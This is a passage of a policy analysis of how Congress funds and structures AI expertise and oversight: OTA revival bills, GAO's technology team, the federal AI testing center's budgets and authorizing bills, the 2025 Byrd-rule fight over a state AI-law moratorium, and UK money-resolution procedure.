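| 2007 | Senate bill to authorize funding | $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011 | Amendment to fund OTA | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2014 | Amendment to fund OTA | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2016 | Amendment to fund OTA | $2.5 million | Failed 179–223 |
| 2017 | Amendment to fund OTA | $2.5 million | Failed 191–236 |
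| 2018 | Amendment to fund OTA | $2.5 million | Failed 195–217 |
| 2019 | House committee's spending bill | $6 million | Final law left it out |

The early bills would have authorized an office that the law already authorized. Supporters later asked for funding instead, but in much smaller amounts. At the $250,000 to $270,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for AI work, a $2.5 million request would pay for about ten people. The sponsors also offered to take the money from other accounts, such as a fund for historic House buildings, so their amendments would not have raised total spending. OTA's opponents were not won over even though the requests were smaller, and the House still refused, splitting largely along party lines in 2018.

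In 2007, Senate appropriators said they had decided against a separate office because of "budget constraints". They instead recommended $750,000 and four positions for technology assessment at GAO.

### The team inside GAO

Congress first turned to the National Academies, requesting 59 reports in 1997–98, up from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress. By 2001–02 the number had fallen back.

GAO's main job is to audit federal programs. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, and GAO chose to assess the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and face recognition, at the border. It published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 it created a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which also audits science programs and gives committees technical help.

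| | OTA | GAO's team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | 49 at the start of the 2019 expansion, with plans for 100–140 |
| Output | About 750 documents of all kinds in 23 years | Close to 40 technology assessments from 2019 to September 2025, plus short explainers |
| Control | Board with equal numbers from each party | Comptroller General, who heads GAO |
| Legal basis | Its own statute | No statute of its own |
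| Money | Its own appropriation | Part of GAO's budget |

OTA published about 33 documents a year, while GAO's team publishes about six assessments. The difference in useful advice is probably smaller, because OTA's total includes background papers and workshop proceedings. GAO also publishes two-page guides to new technologies, including one on AI agents in September 2025. These guides address the old complaint about slowness, though they can't replace a long study. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency could now meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

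GAO is independent of the president, but its science and technology team has less budgetary independence than OTA had. Congress assigned the team its work through instructions in committee reports, and the team's funding depends on GAO's overall budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting that budget by 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, then the Comptroller General, warned that GAO would have to reduce its staff by 63 percent and curtail its science and technology work, even though nobody had singled out that work for closure.

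Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a group that studies Congress, wants an independent technology office with its own budget line. A separate line would protect the office from cuts aimed at GAO's audits, but it would also let Congress close the office by removing one item from a bill, as it did with OTA.

### Advice on AI, 2025–2026

In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked appropriators for $6 million to restart OTA. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of representatives introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. Several sponsors cited AI in the announcement as a reason Congress needs its own experts (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS (Will, *Another bipartisan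 push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). These rules address the complaints about slowness and duplication.

Another proposal would strengthen the GAO team. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body Congress created, offered members two draft bills to introduce. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law for ten years, give it $13.4 million a year, and have it regularly recruit specialists in AI and other fields. If the final text appropriated this money directly, as the commission's summary describes, the team, unlike CAISI, would not have to wait for a separate spending bill each year.

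The second draft, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a small office to direct members' questions to the right experts at GAO and CRS and to hold monthly briefings. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* discusses another option, in which Congress could hire more experts for its own committees. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, so some of this hiring would only replace staff Congress had lost.

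H.R. 10946 specifies no funding and will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The latest request, $6 million, is less than a fifth of OTA's final budget adjusted to 2019 prices. Even if the bill passes, the office can't hire anyone until Congress appropriates money for it.

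## The US federal AI testing center: funded year by year

Congress funds the federal government's AI testing center but has never passed a law to establish it, unlike OTA, which still has a statute even though Congress voted in 1995 to stop funding it. The Biden administration created the center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration has since changed its name, its leaders and some of its reporting lines. Members of Congress have been trying to write the center into law since 2024 and have had little trouble winning committee votes, but they haven't agreed on what it should cost.

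### Three names and no statute

The center began as the AI Safety Institute, which was founded earlier than the late 2024 date given in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In April 2024, four senators had already announced a bill to "formally" establish the institute at NIST, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), which reposted their announcement.

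In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because President Trump had switched to the term "super intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that applied the switch to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language. CAISI had no statute, so a similar exception would not have protected its name.

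The center's leadership changed as often. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

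A month later the Associated Press found that the center's staff had begun giving the White House informal reports. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the story, which raised concerns about the center's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which carried the same story, describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

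The administration didn't need a vote in Congress for any of this. A statute usually fixes an agency's place in the government and its duties, so officials who want to change them have to persuade legislators. The proposed statutes would have given CAISI some of that protection. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would place the center within NIST. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026) would put NIST's director, or someone the director chose, in charge of it.

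Under the Senate bill, AI developers would give the center information voluntarily, and only the center and the company concerned could see anything the company marked as confidential. A White House official who wanted to read a developer's confidential test results would therefore face a legal obstacle. But the bill would not stop the center's staff from briefing the White House on other matters. It would also give the center no new enforcement power, so the center would still depend on developers' cooperation.

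A statute would not protect the center's budget either, as OTA's closure showed.

### At most $10 million for the center

The center's money is a small part of NIST's, and news about NIST's budget can give a misleading impression of what the center receives. Federal Budget IQ quotes the joint explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, the document in which negotiators from both houses tell agencies how to divide their appropriations. It contains several figures for NIST:

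| Purpose | Amount in fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|
| All of NIST | $1.85 billion |
| NIST's main research account | $1.2 billion |
| NIST's research and measurement work on AI | At least $55 million |
| Work through the center | At most $10 million |

To follow the statement, NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI and at most $10 million on the center, so it could give the center much less than $10 million. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, by Chris MacKenzie, describes the $55 million as a maximum too, but the statement's wording is "no less than". The center's $10 million maximum is about half a percent of NIST's total. The same spending law provided three times as much, $30 million, for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

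At the $270,000 per employee that CBO assumed for NIST in 2025, $10 million would pay for 37 people. The center probably can't afford that many, since it also needs computing power to test models.

NIST's own budget has varied widely from one stage of the process to the next:

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount for NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $1.16 billion |
| 2026 | President's request | About $830 million |
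| 2026 | House subcommittee | $1.28 billion |
| 2026 | Enacted | $1.85 billion |
| 2027 | House committee | About $1 billion |
| 2027 | Enacted | Not settled by early December 2026 |

The president's 2026 budget request would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million. MeriTalk reports that the administration justified the cut by criticizing NIST awards for teaching materials that it said promoted a "radical climate agenda". The criticism was unrelated to AI, but the cut would have left less money for every part of NIST, including the center. GAO's technology team faced the same risk in 2025, when House Republicans proposed halving GAO's budget.

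Congress rejected the request and appeared to give NIST an increase of 59 percent. MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had organized a letter asking for more money, welcomed this as a major increase. But most of the increase may not have gone to NIST's ordinary work. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts the House's proposal for 2027 at around $1 billion and describes it as a cut of $160 million. That implies a 2026 budget of about $1.16 billion, almost $700 million below the published total.

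The most likely explanation is that the higher total includes community projects, which are local projects that individual members of Congress request. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats excludes these projects from its $725 million figure for NIST's research in the 2027 bill. If community projects account for the whole gap, the rest of NIST had about the same budget in 2026 as in 2025.

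The 2027 budget was still unfinished more than two months into the fiscal year. The House committee had sent its bill, H.R. 8845, to the floor in May. That bill funds NIST along with NASA, the Justice Department, the Census Bureau and other agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all of them, with substantial extra money to prepare for the 2030 census. The center's $10 million would be about one dollar in every 8,000 of that total.

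A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's funding, so the center was presumably operating at a rate of no more than $10 million a year.

### Two bills in 2024, neither with an estimate

In 2024, a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to write the center into law. The Senate bill was S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced it with Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The House bill was H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

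H.R. 9497 had unusually wide support. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models the center would test, and from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Tech Policy Press reported that the committee approved the bill on September 11 by voice vote, which committees often use when they expect little opposition.

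CBO found that neither bill would affect mandatory spending or revenue, but it did not estimate what either would cost in annual appropriations. H.R. 9497 specified $10 million for the center. For S. 4178, the only figure in CBO's summary is $500,000 to $1.25 million a year for a related nonprofit, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology.

CBO could have estimated more spending under H.R. 9497. In the same table, it estimated the cost of a bill that authorized $5 million a year for NIST to work on biological security, or $25 million in total. CBO expected NIST to spend $23 million of that within five years and the rest later. One difference is that the biosecurity bill divided its money by year, while CBO's summary of H.R. 9497 lists only a single sum of $10 million. CBO was also summarizing many bills at once in the last weeks of a Congress.

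In 2024, CBO estimated costs of $1 million for H.R. 9466 and $3 million for H.R. 9720, two smaller House bills that would have given NIST new tasks without creating a center. These costs were too small to raise budget concerns, but in April 2026 sponsors still had to put similar provisions, on good practice in AI development and on incident tracking, into H.R. 8516.

A low estimate removes one reason to vote against a bill, but House and Senate leaders still have to find time for a vote. The Senate committee voted for S. 4178 on July 31, 2024, but did not report it to the full Senate until December 18, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). That left about two weeks, including the holidays, before the Congress ended and every unfinished bill expired. The Senate took no further action on the bill.

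The bill's breadth may also have hurt it. S. 4178 gave work to four federal science and technology bodies and created prizes for AI research, so a senator could support the center but object to another provision. Congress also had little need to hurry, because the institute already existed. If the bill failed, NIST could keep testing models and appropriators could keep funding it. Sponsors of an entirely new agency, by contrast, can argue that nobody will do the job until Congress acts.

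### From $10 million to $100 million a year

Members of Congress tried again in 2026 with several proposals, which differ by a factor of ten in the annual spending they would authorize for the center. The table includes H.R. 9497 for comparison. The table uses CBO's rate of $270,000 per employee and assumes the center would spend nothing on computing or contractors.

| Proposal | Authorized for the center | Total | Employees the yearly sum could pay for | Progress |
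|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | $10 million | $10 million | 37 | Approved in committee |
| H.R. 8516 (April 2026) | $10 million for 2027 | $10 million | 37 | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $300 million | 370 | Discussion draft |
| House Science Committee bill (June 2026) | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $120 million | 74 | Approved in committee |

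All of these sums are authorizations, so the center would receive the money only if Congress later appropriated it from general federal funds.

H.R. 8516 is the most cautious. NIST would create the center only if appropriations were available, and the bill lists activities that the center "may" undertake, so the center's managers could match the work to the budget. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists $300 million a year in the bill for AI research at the Department of Energy, 30 times the center's amount. The bill covers so many other subjects, from deepfakes to a tax credit for employee training, that the House referred it to seven committees.

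Young and Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill in February 2026 as S. 3952, again with Blackburn and Hickenlooper. It lists 17 functions for the center, from testing the security of AI systems to listing occupations that need more training. If NIST divided $10 million equally among these functions, each would get about $590,000, enough for two employees. As of April, the last action BillTrack50 recorded was a March 19 order to reprint the text.

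The House Science Committee went furthest, voting unanimously on June 25 for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress had provided for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that nobody in the debate over funding asked for less. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

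Obernolte withdrew both amendments. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, supported a higher figure and promised to settle the number later, but said the committee should avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". His remark suggests that a large authorization can lose a bill votes even though it spends nothing by itself. The remark doesn't prove that anyone had threatened to oppose the bill over $100 million, and Obernolte gave a different reason for waiting, saying that it was not yet possible to know how much money the center needed.

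Members of Congress won't learn from a CBO estimate whether 74 employees or 370 would be enough to test the most advanced models. CBO has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO 2026), so Obernolte's bill should get an estimate, while bills still in committee and discussion drafts normally don't. But because the bill names a sum, CBO would probably estimate only how fast the center would spend it. If the center spent its money at the rate CBO expected for NIST's biosecurity work, the estimate for the first five years would be about $92 million for an authorization of $20 million a year, and about $460 million for one of $100 million a year.

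Obernolte's committee also approved five other bills that day that would give NIST new work:

- guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training AI
- a pilot program on documenting AI models
- research on where digital content comes from
- a program to track AI vulnerabilities
- better measurement of the energy and water that data centers use

Each may be cheap, as H.R. 9466 was, but NIST would have to pay for them from the same appropriation as the center unless Congress increased it. The House Appropriations Committee had voted six weeks earlier to cut that appropriation. Under its bill, $100 million for the center would be about a tenth of NIST's budget.

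### Licensing auditors under the Great American AI Act

The largest yearly sum in a published draft is in the proposal that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026, three weeks before the committee vote. The almost 270-page draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models. Members who like the center would have to accept a much more contentious policy to vote for it. The bill that Obernolte took through his committee left that policy out and passed without opposition.

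The draft would also make the center's job bigger. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to set up the center within 60 days, and it lists many duties that the director "shall" carry out. H.R. 8516 uses "may" for most of the same kind of work. If the duties are mandatory and the center has too little money, it will have to do all of them badly or break the law by leaving some out.

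One of these duties is to analyze the reports of independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's new law lets the state designate IVOs for voluntary assessments. Under the federal draft, the government would license them to audit frontier developers. The draft defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $50 million in yearly revenue. An IVO would check whether a developer had complied with the draft's rules on transparency and audits, and whether it had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

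The draft's definition of "acceptable" would make this difficult. A developer would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweighed it, so an auditor would have to estimate those benefits as well as the probability of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the center's staff would need to understand both reports well enough to judge which was more convincing.

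Using private auditors would spare the government the cost of examining every developer itself, but the government would still have to decide which auditors to license and notice when one was too lenient. California's GovOps estimated that just registering AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate looks high, but if federal licensing cost as much, it would use between half and all of the money that Congress allowed the center in 2026. If the center had $100 million a year, licensing would use at most a tenth of it.

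## The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws through a budget bill

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. They put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, because the Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority. But Senate rules limit such a bill to budgetary matters, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving $500 million in federal money. After weeks of argument over how much money states could lose, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

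The ban would have covered automated decision systems as well as AI models. Colorado probably couldn't have enforced SB 24-205, and California would have had the same problem with SB 53 once it became law.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Reconciliation is a faster procedure for bills that change spending, taxes or the debt limit. The law limits Senate debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours, so its supporters don't need 60 votes to reach a final vote (Congressional Research Service, *The Reconciliation Process*, 2026). Congress first adopts a budget resolution that gives certain committees dollar targets. Those committees write changes to the law that meet their targets, and the Budget Committees combine the changes into a bill. Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24.

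Senators soon began adding unrelated measures to these bills. In 1985 Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, complained that one bill contained 122 extraneous items, and the Senate adopted the rule now named after him. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out its six tests. Two of them mattered most for the AI ban:

- A provision must change federal outlays or revenue. It can do this by changing the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money.
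- The budgetary change can't be "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects.

CBO usually supplies the evidence for the first test. A provision can pass this test even if CBO can't estimate the amount, as long as CBO confirms that it would change outlays or revenue. A condition on spending must be necessary to how the government distributes the money, like a rule on who may receive a benefit. One way to check is to delete the condition and see whether the cost estimate changes.

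The second test compares a provision's budgetary effects with its policy effects, so even a very expensive provision can fail. In 2021 senators used this test to strike a minimum wage increase to $15 an hour. CBO had estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years, but the bill would also have directly affected the pay of 17 million workers.

Any senator can challenge a provision by raising a point of order. The presiding senator then rules on it, with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on its rules. If the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill remains. Waiving the rule or overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. Most disputes never reach the floor, because staff take the text to the parliamentarian beforehand for a review known as the "Byrd bath", and sponsors usually rewrite or drop whatever she advises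 against.

Rewriting a provision to comply with the Byrd rule can preserve much of the original policy. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal would break the Byrd rule, so the Senate kept the requirement and cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. She accepted that version because a tax penalty is budgetary. Cruz and his colleagues took a similar approach to the AI ban in 2025.

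### The House's direct ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) put an appropriation and a ban on enforcing state AI laws in the same section. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million, available until September 2035, to update its computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred every state and local government for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, with exceptions for laws that helped companies deploy AI and for some general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

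The ban would also have limited the fees states could charge to pay for oversight. A state could have charged a fee on AI systems only if the fee reflected the state's costs and also applied to comparable systems. A regulator funded only by AI developers, like the Frontier Model Division in SB 1047, would probably have lost its income.

The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, members had added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties.

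The Congressional Budget Office's *E&C Reconciliation Recommendations* (2025), a preliminary estimate, combines the AI section with other parts of the committee's bill that would together reduce deficits by at least $197 billion over ten years, so readers can learn little from it about the AI section alone. The $500 million was about 0.25 percent of that amount. The ban itself had no obvious direct cost to the federal government.

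The ban on enforcing state AI laws faced a problem under the Byrd rule. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the department could update its computers whether or not states enforced their AI laws, so the ban was not a necessary condition of the spending. Any other effect on the budget, such as a change in what agencies paid for AI products, would be remote. The minimum wage increase had a much clearer connection to federal spending and still failed. Some Republicans also had doubts. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn of Texas said he didn't know whether the ban would survive the rule.

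### The Senate's condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. It used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that helps states extend internet access. The committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* describes $500 million in new BEAD money, which states could use for AI infrastructure. A state that received any of the new money would have to pause enforcement of its AI laws for ten years.

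Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributed the change to the Byrd rule, which the House's version would probably have failed. On paper, the new version let states keep enforcing their laws if they gave up a share of the $500 million, a choice the House had denied them.

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21. Axios (2025) reported that it passed her review because parts of the section now had a CBO estimate showing a small effect on the budget. A new $25 million set-aside for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure also helped.

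Sponsors of AI bills usually want the lowest possible cost estimate, but a provision in a reconciliation bill can fail because it costs nothing. Cruz therefore needed his section to cost something. The Congressional Budget Office's *Cost Estimate* (2025), dated June 28, gives only a total for all the Commerce Committee's provisions, a deficit reduction of $43.5 billion through 2034, so it doesn't show the cost of Cruz's section. The AI money equaled about 1 percent of that total.

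A small cost doesn't fully explain the ruling, because a ten-year pause on state AI laws is a much bigger change than $500 million in grants. The parliamentarian may have seen the pause as a genuine condition of the grants, since states that objected could refuse the money and leave some of it unspent. That explanation holds only if refusing the money freed a state from the pause.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

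Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it could apply to the whole program. They disagreed because the Commerce Department had already committed the original $42.45 billion in BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet committed construction money to broadband companies.

Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, traced how three clauses could affect the older money:

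1. The bill restricted new commitments under "this section", a phrase that could mean the whole BEAD law. States might therefore have been unable to pass their grants on to broadband companies without pausing their AI laws.
2. Every state in the program would have to certify that it was complying with the pause, even if it didn't want any new money.
3. The Commerce Department could take back a state's grant for breaking the pause and reissue the money with the new condition attached.

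Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD grant and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. After the $25 million set-aside, $475 million of the new money remained. If the department had divided that in proportion to the original grants, Utah would have received about $3.5 million. Utah therefore would have risked about 90 times as much money under Cantwell's reading as under Cruz's.

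Independent lawyers mostly supported Cantwell on the wording. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also noted that the text prohibited states from enforcing their laws but did not specify that losing the grant was the only penalty. An AI company might therefore have been able to ask a court to block a state's law, or to use the pause as a defense when the state sued it. Arnold and Bullock considered this a second violation of the Byrd rule, because a lawsuit between a state and a company is hard to describe as a condition of a federal grant.

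The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* argued that the June 5 draft applied even to states that took no broadband money. If so, the Senate had kept the House's direct ban and placed it beside a grant program.

MacDonough reopened her review. On June 27, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she approved the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Her decision limited how much pressure the federal government could put on states, but Cruz's staff still had to write that limit into the bill. Arnold and Bullock found that both problems they had identified were still in the text on the afternoon of June 30.

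### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

By then Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the original provision. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* contains the text, which shortened the pause to five years. It exempted general laws on subjects such as children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A state might have had to defend its child safety law in court to find out whether the exemption applied.

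The compromise also limited the pause to states that received some of the new money. But a state that took the money and then broke the pause could lose "grant funds awarded" to it, which seems to include its original BEAD grant. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* interpreted the amendment the same way. Utah could have protected its $317 million by refusing the new grant, but accepting $3.5 million would have put the larger sum at risk for five years.

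| Version | States that would have to pause their AI laws | Utah's money at risk if it kept enforcing them |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | All | None, but it would have no right to enforce them |
| Senate, as Cruz read it | Those taking new money | About $3.5 million |
| Senate, as Cantwell read it | All states in the BEAD program | $317 million |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Those taking new money | About $3.5 million if it refused the new grant; up to about $320 million if it accepted |

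The compromise kept the $500 million, so it would probably have had much the same effect on the federal budget as Cruz's earlier version.

Blackburn then withdrew her support, citing "problems with the language". Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily if she had stayed, and he blamed outside interests for its collapse, according to an Associated Press story that WCCB Charlotte ran as *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Early on July 1 the Senate approved an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the provision. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, as Communications Daily reported in *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51–50 that day, and Trump signed it on July 4.

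Senators were less united than the 99–1 vote suggests. After the compromise failed and Cruz gave up, his allies had little reason to cast a losing vote for an unpopular provision. Microsoft, Meta and White House technology advisers had supported the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Most Republican governors had signed a letter against it, and PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes appeals from parents whose children had died after being harmed online.

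### How the budget rules protected state laws

Senators struck the ban by an ordinary amendment after the parliamentarian had cleared it under the Byrd rule. But the rule had already weakened the policy. The House version would have suspended AI laws in every state, whereas the version the parliamentarian approved would have let a state keep its laws by turning down a small grant. The rewriting also gave opponents several more weeks to organize, and the dispute over BEAD gave senators from rural states reason to worry about money they had already promised voters.

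Budget procedure had also given the ban its best chance of becoming law. In an ordinary bill, it would have needed 60 Senate votes to end debate, and Weil thought it almost certainly lacked them. A reconciliation bill can pass with a simple majority, although the Byrd rule still requires 60 votes to keep any provision ruled extraneous to the budget.

The Byrd rule favors existing law, whether or not that law is good. It makes it hard to use a budget bill to abolish oversight, and in 2025 the parliamentarian advised against a provision to close the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies. It would be equally hard to use a budget bill to create a federal agency with power to license AI developers, because that power would matter far more than the agency's budget.

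### A funding condition without a vote

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that again tied broadband money to state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, make them ineligible for certain BEAD funds left over after states had paid for broadband construction. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

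An executive order avoids the Byrd rule, a CBO estimate and a Senate vote like the one that defeated Cruz's provision. But a president can attach only those conditions to grants that existing grant laws permit, and a state that loses money can challenge the decision in court. The order also can't cancel a state's AI law by itself. The Great American AI Act would block some state laws directly, but as an ordinary bill it would face the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which the House tried to avoid in 2025.

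## Britain and the European Union: who may propose spending

In the British Parliament, only the government can ask the House of Commons to authorize new spending. If the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, amends a bill in a way that would cost money, members of the Commons (MPs) can reject the amendment for that reason alone. The Byrd rule, by contrast, applies to provisions that have too little to do with the budget.

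A bill to create a British AI Authority would have needed the government to request the authority's funding. The rule on Lords amendments mattered in 2025, when members of the Lords tried to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission proposes nearly all laws and must publish a cost forecast with any proposal that affects the EU budget.

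### A motion that only ministers can move

A bill needs a money resolution if it would require public spending on something that no earlier Act has authorized. According to UK Parliament's *Money resolutions*, the Commons normally votes on this separate motion right after the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles. Like an American authorization, a money resolution permits spending under the bill but doesn't provide the money, which comes later through the government's yearly spending plans. The resolution usually doesn't name a sum.

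Only ministers can move money resolutions, which they do as a formality for their own bills. UK Parliament's *Money resolutions and Ways and Means resolutions for Private Members' Bills*, a guide for MPs who aren't ministers, explains that a committee can't fully consider clauses that require spending until the Commons has passed the resolution. A government that dislikes another MP's bill that requires spending can therefore keep it in committee by not moving the resolution, without voting against the bill.

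In 2018, the government's control over financial motions held up a bill on parliamentary constituencies from Afzal Khan, a Labour MP. UK Parliament's *Urgent Question* (2018) summarizes his exchange with Andrea Leadsom, the minister who managed Commons business. She called this control a long-standing constitutional principle, and he called the government's actions deeply undemocratic. In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2018), Khan complained that ministers had moved money resolutions for two other bills ahead of his, including one from an MP who had come 13th in the ballot for debating time, while Khan had come third. He argued that the government was using the procedure because it lacked the votes to defeat him.

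A bill that starts in the Lords needs a further step, because peers can't impose charges on the public. Before sending the bill to the Commons, they add a clause stating that nothing in it imposes any charge. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, describes this as a "privilege amendment". The clause is a legal fiction, and MPs normally remove it once they have approved the spending.

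### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

In November 2023, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate AI. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require a minister to create an AI Authority with 11 functions. The authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, monitor risks across the economy, support trials of new products and accredit independent auditors.

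The bill would also create work for the authority by placing duties on others. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the authority a record of all the third-party data they used. Reading those records properly would take a large technical staff.

The bill specifies no sum for any of this and has no funding clause. Ministers could require fees by regulation, but the authority would need staff before it could collect any. Ministers could also use regulations to change the authority's functions or dissolve it, if both Houses approved. The US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment more easily, by leaving it out of a spending bill.

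After the bill won a second reading in the Commons, a minister would have had to move a money resolution to authorize the authority's spending. The fees might also have needed a ways and means resolution, the equivalent for taxes and some other charges. The government would therefore have had to support creating the authority, though it could have settled the budget later.

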